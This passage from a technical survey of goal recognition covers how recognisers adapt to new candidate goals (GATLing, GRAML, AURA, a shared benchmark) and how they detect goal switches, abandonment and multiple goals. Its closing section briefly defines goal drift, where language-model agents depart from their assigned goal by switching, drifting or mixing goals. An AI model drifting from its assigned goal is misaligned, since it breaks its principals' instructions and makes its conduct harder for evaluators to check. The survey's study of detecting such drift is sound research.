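L + n(A + mR)

where L is the time for domain learning, A is the time to adapt to one list, and R is the time for one inference. The earlier methods spend this time in different places:

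| Method | Domain learning | Goal adaptation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-difference planner | No computation, but a person has to describe the domain | None | Two planner runs per goal |
| GRAQL | None | Full training for each new goal | Short |
| GRNet | Long, with tens of thousands of solved examples | None, if the network has an output for every fact in the new goals | Short |

GRAQL takes 485 seconds to train per goal, or about 32 minutes for a list of four. If it then saves 1.9 seconds per problem compared with a planner, the list has to stay the same for about 1,000 problems before the time saved makes up for the training time.

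The total time is not always the right measure, because a recogniser can prepare while it waits. If the visitor spends an hour driving to the town, the app has an hour to adapt to the list of attractions. Once the visitor is walking between exhibits, the app may have only a few seconds.

### Mixing the Q-functions of a few base goals

GATLing, the method proposed in *ODGR*, shortens adaptation by reusing earlier training. It learns Q-functions in advance for a few base goals, then mixes them to approximate the Q-function of each new goal g:

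Q_g(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weight of base goal i depends on its direction. If u is the vector to the new goal and vᵢ is the vector to the base goal, the cosine of the angle between them is

wᵢ = (u · vᵢ) / (|u| |vᵢ|)

The weight is 1 if both goals lie in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the base goals on the small grid from the first section are B and D, and C is new. From the start, C is two cells right and four up, B is four up, and D is two right. The cosine is 16 / (4 × √20), or 0.89, for B and 4 / (2 × √20), or 0.45, for D. With ideal Q-functions for the base goals, the values of the first move are:

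| First move | Q for B | Q for D | Mixture for C | True Q for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 72.9 | 72.9 | 97.8 | 59.0 |
| Right | 59.0 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 59.0 |
| Left | 59.0 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 47.8 |

The mixed values are much too high, but their scale cancels out if the recogniser turns them into probabilities with GRAQL's ratio. The mixture gives probabilities of 0.35 for up, 0.34 for right and 0.31 for left, close to the 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29 that the true values give.

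In tests on an empty 8-by-8 grid with two to four candidate goals, adaptation took 1.56 seconds per goal, compared with 485 seconds for training a new Q-function. Average accuracy was 0.97 with the mixture and 0.99 with retraining. If each base goal also takes 485 seconds to learn, the method saves time once there are more new goals than base goals.

This method works best on an empty grid, because there the agent should move in the direction of its goal. Suppose we add the two walls from the first section, which force an agent heading for C to start by moving right. The walls do not change the value of any first move for B or D, so the mixture for C stays the same and still ranks moving up above moving right. The recogniser would therefore treat a move up as stronger evidence for C than a move right, although moving up now wastes two steps.

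In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) describe the method as limited to empty navigation domains with discrete states and goals. Outside navigation, it is unclear what the weights would be, because goals such as making an omelette or making a pancake do not lie in different directions.

### Learning which traces lead to the same goal

GRAML does not need a new policy because it compares the observations directly with example traces, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The comparison has to allow for different routes to the same goal. On the small grid, an agent can reach C by going up and then right, or right and then up. These two routes share no cells between the start and the goal, but a route to B and a route to C can begin with the same four moves.

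During domain learning, GRAML therefore trains a network to judge whether two traces lead to the same goal:

1. It trains agents to reach a set of base goals, which don't have to include any goal that later appears on a list.
2. It records traces from these agents and removes random parts, so that the network also learns from incomplete traces.
3. It pairs up the traces and labels each pair y = 1 if both lead to the same goal, or y = 0 if they do not.
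4. It passes the two traces of each pair through two copies of an LSTM with the same weights. Each copy turns its trace into a list of numbers, called an embedding.

The similarity of two embeddings v and w is

ŷ = exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|)

and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Suppose the embeddings are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7). The distance between them is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so their similarity is 0.74. If the traces lead to the same goal, the loss is 0.30, and training pulls the embeddings closer. If they lead to different goals, the loss is 1.35, and training pushes them apart.

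The loss, as printed, is infinite when two agents with different goals have identical partial traces. On the small grid, for example, both agents may move up twice, one on the way to A and the other on the way to C. Their partial traces have the same embedding, so the similarity is 1. Software can cap the loss, but training cannot lower the similarity. This problem should matter less for continuous movement, where two traces are rarely identical.

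A new goal requires no further training of the network, only at least one example trace that leads to the goal. GRAML has two versions, which get this trace in different ways:

- The base-goal version trains a separate agent for each base goal. It then relies on an expert to supply traces for new goals, or on a planner that finds them by trying out actions in a simulator.
- The shared-policy version trains one goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input. It uses the same policy to generate traces for new goals.

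To recognise a goal, GRAML cuts each example trace to the length of the observed one and computes the embeddings. It returns the goal whose examples have the highest average similarity to the observations. Averaging over several examples can lower the score of a goal that has several routes. If the agent's route has a similarity of 0.9 to one example for C and 0.1 to another, C scores 0.5 and ranks below a goal whose examples all score 0.6. The method therefore depends on the network having learned to place different routes to C close together. In one maze, Shamir and Mirsky found that the network placed two dissimilar traces to the same corner close together.

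### How well GRAML adapts

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six environments, with about 200 recognition problems in each and between three and nine goals per list. They compared the base-goal version with GRAQL and DRACO, which trained on the new goals directly. They compared the shared-policy version with a variant of DRACO that also uses a shared policy. The table shows accuracy when the recogniser received the first 30% of a trace, a random 30%, or all of it:

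| Environment | Compared with | First 30%: GRAML | First 30%: other | Random 30%: GRAML | Random 30%: other | All: GRAML | All: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | GRAQL | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Point mazes | DRACO | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Parking | Shared-policy DRACO | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Robot arm | Shared-policy DRACO | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

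Shamir and Mirsky describe GRAML as comparable to or better than the other methods in many scenarios. Across all levels of observability, GRAML scored lower than the methods with separate policies in 12 of 14 cases, by at most eight percentage points, and higher than shared-policy DRACO in 11 of 14. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in return for much faster adaptation.

GRAML adapted to new goals much faster than DRACO, though by less than the reported times suggest. Training DRACO on a list of five parking goals took ten hours, while the shared-policy version of GRAML adapted to a parking list in 36 seconds and to a robot-arm list in 87 seconds. Shamir and Mirsky give the base-goal version an adaptation time of zero because they assume that an expert supplies the example traces. In the continuous environments, these traces came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose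 training time is not counted. That training would be unnecessary if a person demonstrated the new goal once. In the grid worlds, the planner needed an average of 75 seconds per goal.

They also report that shared-policy DRACO exceeded a two-hour limit on adaptation. This is hard to explain, because DRACO learns its shared policy before the list of candidate goals arrives and should then need little time to adapt. They may have counted the time it spent learning the domain as adaptation.

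In the parking environment, accuracy rose with the number of base goals and fell with the number of candidate goals. The shared-policy version was more accurate there than the base-goal version, but it had 20 base goals instead of 5, and Shamir and Mirsky do not expect it to do better with equal numbers. Its advantage is that extra base goals require little extra training. Its single policy trained for 1 million steps, while five separate agents at 300,000 steps each needed 1.5 million.

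If the base goals cover only part of the space, the network may not be able to distinguish goals elsewhere. Shamir and Mirsky leave the question of how to choose the base goals to future research.

### One policy for every goal

A goal-conditioned policy can also replace the separate policies in a method like DRACO. It gives the probability π(a | s, g) of each action a, given the state s and the goal g. During training, each episode has a different goal, and the policy learns to maximise the expected reward over all of them:

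J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g)]

Here γ is the discount per step, and the expectation is taken over the choice of goal as well as the agent's actions and their effects. On the small grid, the policy's input would include the coordinates of the goal cell. After training on many goal cells, the policy may also work for new ones, since neighbouring goals usually require similar moves. Fang and colleagues' networks already work this way.

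Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, make this part of a wider problem in which the domain can change too. They write it as

⟨p_D, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ⟩

where each Tₜ is a recognition problem with its own domain, candidate goals and observations. The distribution p_D describes which domains are likely, and is available before the first problem. The recogniser also keeps a memory M of what it has learned. For problem t, it returns the goal g in the current list that maximises

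P(g | Oₜ, Mₜ₋₁)

Online dynamic goal recognition is the special case with a single domain. If the list of goals is also fixed, the problem becomes the one GRAQL and DRACO address.

Their general solution, AURA (adaptive universal recognition algorithm), prepares the memory before the first problem and updates it after each one. In between, it adapts to the domain and the goals as they arrive. In the version for a single domain, the memory contains a goal-conditioned policy. When a new goal arrives, AURA can:

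- use the policy as it is;
- train it a little more on that goal, for example if the goal lies in a region where the policy has had little practice;
- retrieve a stored policy, if the same goal has come up before.

Elhadad and colleagues tested the first option on a simulated robot arm, using 20 problems with four candidate goals each and 10% of the actions visible. To keep the comparison fair, they trained DRACO with the same algorithm as AURA instead of its original one. The shared policy needed about 1,400 training iterations to reach its best performance, while a single-goal policy needed about 400. Training separate policies would therefore take about 1,200 iterations for three goals and 1,600 for four, so the shared policy needs less training when there are four or more goals.

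A recogniser may not need to wait until the policy is fully trained. The shared policy identified every goal correctly after 600 iterations, well before it had finished learning to move the arm. That is less training than two separate policies require. DRACO's separate policies were less accurate under the same conditions, even after their full 400 iterations each.

This may be because separately trained policies differ in ways unrelated to their goals. For example, one may have learned to move the arm faster than another. The recogniser compares the observed actions with those of each policy, so a difference in speed could outweigh a small difference in direction. A shared policy is less likely to vary between goals in these unrelated ways.

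Elhadad and colleagues also conclude that the shared policy handles noise better, which they varied from 0% to 90%. They define x% noise as the agent following its trained policy with probability x% and otherwise acting at random. By that definition, an agent with 0% noise would always act at random and no method could recognise its goal, so they probably meant the opposite.

A shared policy takes less training than a separate policy for each goal only when there are enough goals, and how many are enough depends on the task. In their earlier paper, Elhadad and Mirsky trained policies in a four-room maze, where the agent received a better reward only within half a metre of the goal. A shared policy took about 2 million update steps to become nearly optimal. In one run, a policy for a single goal took 200,000 or 300,000 steps (the paper gives both figures). By that measure, a shared policy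 takes less training only after about seven to ten goals.

A second run for the same single goal, which differed only in its random starting conditions, had not converged after 2 million steps. If such failures are common, a shared policy could be worthwhile even for one goal. It may be easier to train because it practises with goals all over the maze, including easy ones near the start. But this comparison is between individual training runs, and the paper does not report how accurately any of the policies recognised goals.

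### New domains as well as new goals

A shared policy trained in one maze may be of little use in another. For changing domains, Elhadad and colleagues use meta-learning, which looks for a set of network weights that is a good starting point for further training. If θ stands for these weights and Jᵢ for the expected reward on practice task i, a small training step on that task gives

θᵢ = θ + α ∇Jᵢ(θ)

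where α is the size of the step. Meta-learning then adjusts θ to increase the sum of the rewards Jᵢ(θᵢ), measured after the step. The starting weights may perform poorly on every task as long as a little training makes them perform well.

The first test used a 9-by-9 grid and practice tasks with different goals and lava tiles. The meta-learned policy trained for about 100 further iterations on each new goal, compared with 350 for DRACO and 700 for GRAQL. These were the average F-scores, with ten problems for each number of goals:

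| Actions visible | Goals | Meta-learned AURA | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

AURA was no more accurate than DRACO here, but its training for each goal was shorter. It also needed 150 iterations of meta-training beforehand. Each of those iterations covers several practice tasks, so simply adding 150 to the number of training iterations for each goal would understate the total training.

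The gap between AURA and DRACO was largest in the second test. AURA's policy was first trained in mazes of between 6 by 6 and 9 by 9 cells, then adapted to an 11-by-11 maze with four rooms. It trained for about 500 iterations per goal, compared with about 1,000 for DRACO. With 1% of the steps visible, AURA had an F-score of 0.90 and DRACO 0.40, with either two or three candidate goals. With 3% visible, AURA scored 1.00 and DRACO 0.90.

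Each score comes from ten problems, so 0.90 and 0.40 mean nine and four right answers. Four out of ten is slightly worse than a coin toss with two goals and close to chance with three. Shamir and colleagues report that an episode in this type of maze lasts about 80 steps. If the same is true here, 1% is about one step and 3% is two or three. DRACO therefore seems to have done no better than chance after a single step, but it was nearly always right after a couple more. AURA's lead in this test is in an extreme case, though it would be useful to a robot that has to react at once.

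The results table also lists AURA's accuracy as 0.99 with three goals and 1% visible. Nine right answers out of ten would give a per-goal accuracy of 0.93, so the 0.99 is probably a misprint.

The agent's reward rose much faster when further training started from the meta-learned weights than when it started from scratch, taking about 10 iterations in the maze instead of 200 or more. But the recognition tests used the policies after 500 iterations, so they do not show whether AURA could recognise a new goal after only 10, which matters more for a robot that has just received a new list of candidate goals.

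The meta-learned version also requires all domains to have the same kinds of states and actions. It can move from one maze to another, but not from a maze to a kitchen. AURA is designed to learn from each problem, but Elhadad and colleagues kept the shared weights fixed during these tests to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network has already learned.

### A shared benchmark

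Shamir and colleagues' software runs several of these methods on the same problems, which makes them easier to compare. The gr-libs package contains the recognisers and the test problems, and gr-envs contains the six environments from the GRAML tests. The environments needed some changes because standard versions often don't let a researcher choose the goal. The software also includes trained agents, so a researcher can test a new recogniser without first training agents for days.

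Their baseline results cover four environments. The table shows accuracy when the recogniser received the first half of the trace or all of it:

| Environment | Visible | DRACO, separate policies | AURA, shared policy | GRAML, shared policy | GRAML, base goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | First half | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | All | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Parking | First half | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
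| Parking | All | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Four-room maze | First half | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Four-room maze | All | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Maze with obstacle | First half | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Maze with obstacle | All | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The shared policy does well on the robot arm, the only environment where Elhadad and colleagues tested it without further training, but badly elsewhere. In the four-room maze, its accuracy is 0.22 whether it receives 30% of the trace or all of it. A recogniser that always named the same goal from a list of four or five would score about the same. Shared-policy DRACO, which works almost the same way, has nearly identical scores in all four environments.

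Too little training may be part of the reason. The software trained its shared policies for 1 million steps, half of what Elhadad and Mirsky needed in a four-room maze. But this cannot easily explain the results for GRAML, whose shared-policy version identified 97% of the goals in the same maze. That version also uses a goal-conditioned policy to generate its example traces, which would have been useless if the policy's actions had not depended on its goal. The failure may therefore lie in how AURA compares actions with the policy, or in a fault in the test setup. AURA's option of further training on difficult goals might also help, but it would slow adaptation.

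The parking results also qualify GRAML's advantage over DRACO. In Shamir and Mirsky's own tests, GRAML easily beat DRACO in this environment, but it beat only the shared-policy variant. DRACO with separate policies is right in at least 95% of the benchmark's parking problems, even with only the first 30% of the trace, so GRAML trades some accuracy there for fast adaptation.

Each benchmark problem changes the list of candidate goals only once, from the base goals used in training to a single new set. The tests therefore measure how well a method adapts to one change. They don't cover the visitor's whole day, in which the list changes repeatedly and a recogniser could benefit from what it learned about earlier lists.

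## Agents that change goals during an episode

A recogniser receives a new list of candidate goals when a new recognition problem starts, but it receives no signal when a visitor on the way to the castle decides to see the museum instead. It has to infer this goal switch from the visitor's actions, which are also its only evidence about the goal. It must also avoid classifying other detours as switches, such as going back for a forgotten ticket, which changes the visitor's plan but not the goal.

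### Why a fixed-goal recogniser lags

Suppose there are two candidate goals, A and B. At each step, the agent moves towards its current goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2, so each step favours the goal it moves towards by 4 to 1. The agent takes ten steps towards A, then switches its goal to B and heads there.

With equal priors, the odds in favour of A after ten steps are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Each step towards B divides those odds by four, so they return to even after ten such steps, and B becomes more likely at the eleventh. A recogniser that multiplies likelihoods over the whole episode therefore favours the new goal only once the agent has taken one more step towards it than it took towards the old one. If a cook works on a soup for half an hour and then switches to a salad, the recogniser may continue to rate soup as more likely for another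 half hour.

The calculation would be right for an agent that never changes its goal, since ten steps each way would then be evenly balanced evidence. To react faster, the recogniser needs a different model of the agent.

### A filter that allows switches

The simplest such model assumes that the agent changes its goal with a small probability g at each step. Let b(G) be the current probability of goal G, and n the number of candidate goals. The recogniser then makes two calculations for each new action:

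1. Predict. Before using the action, it moves a little probability from each goal to the others:

   b⁻(G) = (1 − g) b(G) + g Σ b(G′) / (n − 1), where the sum runs over the other goals

2. Update. It then weights each goal by how likely the action is under that goal's policy:

   b(G) = π(a | s, G) b⁻(G) / Σ π(a | s, G′) b⁻(G′), where the sum runs over all goals

This is the standard filter for a hidden Markov model, with the goal as the hidden state. If g is 0, the prediction step changes nothing, and the filter gives the same result as the policy log-likelihood.

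With g = 0.05, the agent keeps a goal for 20 steps on average. While it walks towards A, the probability of A levels off at 98.3%, because each prediction step lowers it to 93.5% and each new step towards A raises it again. When the agent first steps towards B, the update gives

0.2 × 0.935 / (0.2 × 0.935 + 0.8 × 0.065) = 0.78

A second step towards B lowers the probability of A to 43%, so the filter prefers B after two steps instead of eleven. The speed depends on g:

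| g | Long run towards A | 1 step towards B | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 95% | 80% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 78% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 92.5% | 44% | 18% | 10% |

The drawback is that a single stray step also cuts the probability of A to 78%. This is unavoidable, because the filter cannot distinguish a stray step from the first step after a switch. If the agent then continues towards A, the probability recovers to 92% after one step and 97% after two. With a fixed-goal recogniser, the stray step would barely change the probability of A, and the odds would still be 262,144 to 1 in favour of A.

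In this example, one step in five is a stray. The probability of two in a row is 0.04, close to the 0.05 probability of a switch, which is why the filter is close to 50/50 after two steps towards B. A robot that acts only when it is 90% sure would pause at every stray step. With g = 0.01 it would carry on, but it would need three steps to detect a real switch.

### Forgetting old evidence

A recogniser can also react to switches without modelling them, by giving old observations less weight. One way is to multiply the log-odds by a factor λ below 1 before adding the evidence from each new action. Another is to use only the last few actions. The table shows the probability of A after a long run towards A and then several steps towards B:

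| Steps towards B | Filter, g = 0.05 | Discounting, λ = 0.8 | Last five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 43% | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 16% | 54% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% | 2% |

With these settings, discounting and the five-action window are less affected by a stray step but take longer to detect a change of goal. A smaller λ or a shorter window would reverse that.

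The methods also differ in how they remove old evidence. Discounting removes the same share of the log-odds at every step. The filter removes about a tenth when the goals are nearly level, but a third when A is at 98.3%. Weak evidence can therefore build up under the filter, but the probability of A cannot get too high for later evidence to reverse. A window drops each action at a fixed age. After five actions that fit both goals equally well, the probability of A is back to 50% with the window, but still 79% with the filter and 91% with discounting.

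A constant g also has the odd implication that the most likely duration of a goal is a single step, however small g is, and that an agent is as likely to drop a goal it has just started as one it has pursued for an hour. A hidden semi-Markov model replaces g with a distribution over how long each goal lasts. Suppose making tea takes four, five or six steps, with equal probability. The probability that the agent moves on is then zero after each of the first three steps, 1/3 after the fourth, 1/2 after the fifth and 1 after the sixth. The recogniser would treat an action that doesn't fit tea-making as noise at the second step, but as a likely switch at the fifth.

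A recogniser that models how long goals last has to track how long the agent has pursued each one. Ten goals that can last up to 50 steps need 500 probabilities instead of ten. Someone also has to supply the durations or estimate them from past episodes. Durations are most useful when agents switch goals because they have finished something. They are less useful when an agent can give up a goal at any point, as when a visitor on the way to a castle decides not to go.

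### What people infer when an agent turns

People's judgements are close to those of a switching filter, at least in simple mazes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared them with four models. All four assume that the agent mostly takes efficient steps, and a softmax parameter β controls how consistently it does so. They differ in the goals they allow:

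- The fixed-goal model gives the agent one goal until it arrives.
- The changing-goal model lets the agent change its goal after any action, with a probability set by γ.
- The subgoal model lets the agent visit another place on the way to its final goal.
- The latest-move model ignores everything except the most recent action.

The latest-move model is the changing-goal model with γ = 1, where the goal at each step does not depend on the one before. This suggests that γ is the probability of drawing a fresh goal, which may be the same as the old one. With three equally likely goals, γ = 0.25 would then correspond to g = 0.17.

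In the first experiment, 16 people watched an agent, shown as a dot, move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall. The animation paused at various points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the most informative mazes, goal A was at the top, goal B was at the bottom, and the wall had a gap that an agent heading for B would have gone through. When the agent walked around the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even if its last few moves fitted both equally well. The latest-move model gave A and B about the same probability. If the agent then stepped clearly towards B, people immediately rated B more likely, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

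In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same agent, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with people's answers:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
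|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model fitted people's answers best in the first two experiments. In the first experiment, it fitted only slightly better than the latest-move model because the two make similar predictions for most paths, and nearly all of the difference comes from the mazes with a gap. The fixed-goal model could fit people's answers only with a low β, which amounts to treating every turn as noise.

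The hindsight task distinguishes the models more clearly. The fixed-goal and subgoal models give one answer for the whole path, but people gave different answers for different points along it. Later moves can also change which goal seems likely at an earlier step. In the example with A and B, the filter gives A a probability of 78% when the agent first steps towards B. If the agent then takes three more steps towards B, the probability that A was still its goal at that first step falls to 23%.

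In the third experiment, the subgoal model fitted people's judgments best. When several journeys bent through the same spot, people expected the agent to go there again. Under the changing-goal model, each bend is an unrelated change of mind, so earlier bends don't make another one in the same place more likely. In all three experiments, the model that matched people best also gave the observed paths the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use the evidence to infer the type of goal an agent has as well as the particular goal.

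These correlations measure agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong. In the first two experiments, the researchers made each path by choosing a destination and then a route around the wall or through the gap. The agents therefore never changed goals, but both the people and the model inferred changes from detours. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about earlier goals may also have encouraged them to infer changes. The best-fitting γ rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second.

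### Expected actions that never come

An agent can also drop a goal without taking up a new one. If it has several goals, the only sign may be that it stops working on one of them. Geib and Goldman (2003) look for this sign in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*. Their patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), explains the method in detail and proposes it for protecting critical computer systems, such as those that control chemical plants. A security system that doesn't detect abandoned goals has to keep checking a growing number of plans that nobody intends to finish.

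The method uses a plan library. At each moment it keeps a pending set, which contains every action that the agent's earlier actions have made possible. If all pending actions are equally likely, the probability that the agent does nothing towards goal G between steps s and t is

Π (1 − mᵢ / |PSᵢ|)

where |PSᵢ| is the size of the pending set at step i, mᵢ is the number of actions in it that would contribute to G, and the product runs from s to t. If this probability falls below a threshold chosen by the user, the method concludes that the agent has abandoned G and removes its actions from the pending set.

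Geib and Goldman use an abstract example that could describe making tea and feeding two cats. Making tea requires boiling the water, adding the tea and pouring, in that order. Feeding a cat takes one action. The agent boils the water, adds the tea, feeds one cat and then feeds the other. At the third step, the pending set contains pouring, feeding the first cat and feeding the second, so the probability of not pouring is 2/3. At the fourth, it contains pouring and feeding the remaining cat, so the probability is 1/2. The probability of not pouring at either step is therefore 1/3, too high to conclude that the agent has given up on the tea.

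The number of actions needed grows with the number of other actions the agent has pending. If one of two pending actions contributes to the goal, the probability falls below 5% after five actions that do not contribute. If one of ten contributes, it takes 29. Different combinations of goals and plans can explain the same observations, so the method applies the test to each explanation separately. The probability that the agent has abandoned G is the total probability of the explanations in which it has done so, divided by the total probability of all explanations.

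A full model would consider every combination of goals that the agent might drop after each action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each needs a prior probability. The shortcut avoids this, and it can also use unequal probabilities for the pending actions if someone supplies them. If it treats those actions as equally likely, it could mistake a baker who does other things while the dough rises for one who has given up on the bread. A missed observation causes the same problem, for example when the agent pours the tea while the camera is pointed elsewhere.

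*Detecting commitment abandonment by monitoring sub optimal steps* presents a domain-independent method for detecting when an agent has abandoned a goal it committed to. The method monitors whether the agent's steps are still efficient for that goal and whether the agent has reached a state from which the goal is impossible. The paper reports that the method detects abandonment in nearly all cases.

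### Several goals at once

A cook who leaves a soup to simmer and starts on a salad still intends to finish the soup, so the cook has two goals at once. A switching filter cannot represent this because it allows only one goal at a time. It would lower the probability that soup is the goal while the cook chops lettuce and raise it again when the cook returns to the pot.

*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines multi-goal recognition as the task of inferring a set of goals. In its example, an agent in a crafting game wants a stick and a plank. Both need wood, so the agent may collect enough for both before making either. Training a Q-function for every possible set of goals would take 32 Q-functions for five candidate goals and more than a million for 20.

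They train one Q-function per goal instead, as GRAQL does, and compare each goal's policy with the observed actions. For every action, they compute −log π(a | s), which avoids the problem with GRAQL's printed divergence. They then keep a moving average of these values:

kₜ = 0.95 kₜ₋₁ + 0.05 × (−log π(aₜ | sₜ))

A correction removes the effect of starting the average at zero. The recogniser returns every goal whose average is within 2.5 of the lowest. The recogniser therefore excludes a goal only if that goal's policy makes a typical recent action at least 12 times less likely than the best goal's policy does.

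The moving average also helps with goal switches, since it discounts old evidence. In the example with ten steps towards A, B would have the lower average after seven steps in the other direction, rather than eleven. But neither goal would ever drop out, because a ratio of 4 to 1 is well below 12 to 1. Keeping both goals is reasonable if the agent may be pursuing both, but not if it has given up on A.

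In one example from Dann and colleagues, an agent wants an axe, a bed and a bridge. It first collects iron, which only the axe and the bridge require, so the recogniser rates the bed as a very unlikely goal. The bed's score improves later, as the agent collects wood. Dann and colleagues accept such mistakes because they only need to predict the agent's next few actions.

Their tests measure how well an agent plans around its partner, not how often the recogniser finds the right set of goals. Over ten scenarios and four types of partner, a planner that used the recogniser scored an average of 0.79 points more than one that ignored its partner, and 0.20 points less than one that was told the partner's goals. It beat the planner that ignored its partner in all 40 combinations, even in a scenario where the partner's only goal, a stick, was not on the recogniser's list of possible goals. The list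 did include a plank, which also needs wood, so the recogniser could still predict some of the competition for wood.

### Recovering changing rewards from recordings

All these recognisers start with a list of known goals. A biologist with a recording of a mouse in a maze has no such list, and the mouse may alternate between looking for water, exploring and resting. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would fit one reward function to the whole recording, and the result might be a compromise that describes none of these activities.

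The methods of Surana and Srivastava (2014) and Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) allow the reward to change during a recording, as does SWIRL (2025). *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) cites two such papers on animal behaviour, one on "dynamic" inverse reinforcement learning and one on switching rewards that also depend on history.

One general approach is to combine the switching filter with reward learning. The researcher chooses a number of reward functions and starts with rough guesses. The program then repeats two steps:

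1. It estimates which reward function was active at each moment, using the whole recording. As in the hindsight task, later actions count as evidence about earlier ones.
2. It adjusts each reward function to fit the moments when it was probably active, and re-estimates how often the animal switches.

Alternatively, the reward can change gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) writes it as

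r(s, a, t) = φ(s, a) · w(t)

where φ lists features of a state and action, such as being close to water, and w(t) contains their weights at time t. As a mouse drinks, the weight on water could fall while the weight on its nest rises. The method first learns reusable patterns of behaviour and then works out the reward weights from them. The second step involves a sum over all states, which is feasible only if the states are discrete, so the paper checks the recovered rewards only in discrete settings. Its experiments include a grid world and a lunar landing simulator with known rewards, followed by recordings of mice in a maze and moving freely.

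The simulations are important because nobody knows a mouse's true reward function. A model can predict the mouse's movements well and still explain them wrongly. Switching goals would explain why a mouse leaves the water after drinking, but so would a single reward for water that depends on how recently the mouse drank. A model with enough reward functions could also describe noise as a series of short-lived goals, so researchers need to test it on recordings they didn't use to fit it.

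### Testing learned recognisers on switches

The tests of GRAQL, DRACO, GRAIL, GRAML and AURA in the earlier sections all use agents that keep one goal per episode, so they do not measure how quickly these recognisers detect a change of goal. Dann and colleagues' recogniser uses learned policies and discounts old evidence, but they judged it by the planner's scores.

Adding the filter to a recogniser that has a policy for each goal would take little work and no further training, because the update needs only the probability of each action. DRACO and GRAIL would first have to turn their distances into probabilities. GRAML would need larger changes, since it compares the whole observed trace with examples that each lead to a single goal. After a switch, the agent may also be in states that the policy for its new goal does not cover. For example, an agent that walks most of the way to A and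 then turns towards B passes through states that an agent heading straight for B would rarely visit.

The group that built BALI has tested switches with another kind of learned model. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, consider a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes while the person may change to another part-way through. Their main model is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 300,000 action sequences to predict the recipe, and it was right for 87% of the sequences they held back. The robot also has a bank of possible action sequences for each recipe, which it uses to detect switches:

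1. It tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant.
2. After each new action, it checks whether any of these subsets fits a sequence in the bank.
3. If none does, it infers a switch. It then looks for earlier actions that could also serve the new goal, and drops those that appear in the fewest recipes first.
4. It chooses its own next action to help with the likely recipes and to leave the person with steps that reveal which one it is.

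In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The berries were still useful, so the robot did not have to start over. A recursive Bayesian filter, which works much like the switching filter above, did not converge on the parfait as the goal until the last step.

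In simulation, Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with one switch per session. Their method found the new goal sooner than the Bayesian filter and wasted fewer steps, whether cooks were efficient or had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. When the cook never switched, both methods made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. The new method tracks relevant past actions, and its robot also acts to make the person's goal clearer. With the Bayesian filter, the robot only waits for informative actions, although it could use the same active strategy. It is therefore unclear from the results how much of the gain comes from detecting switches better. The new method also needs a complete list of recipes, and it assumes that the person and robot take turns and that nobody repeats an action,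 although a real cook might stir the soup twice.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language model agents usually receive their goal in writing, so an evaluator knows what they are supposed to do but still has to infer from their actions whether they are doing it. Researchers call a departure from the assigned goal "goal drift". An agent may switch goals completely, move away from the assigned goal gradually, or mix two goals.

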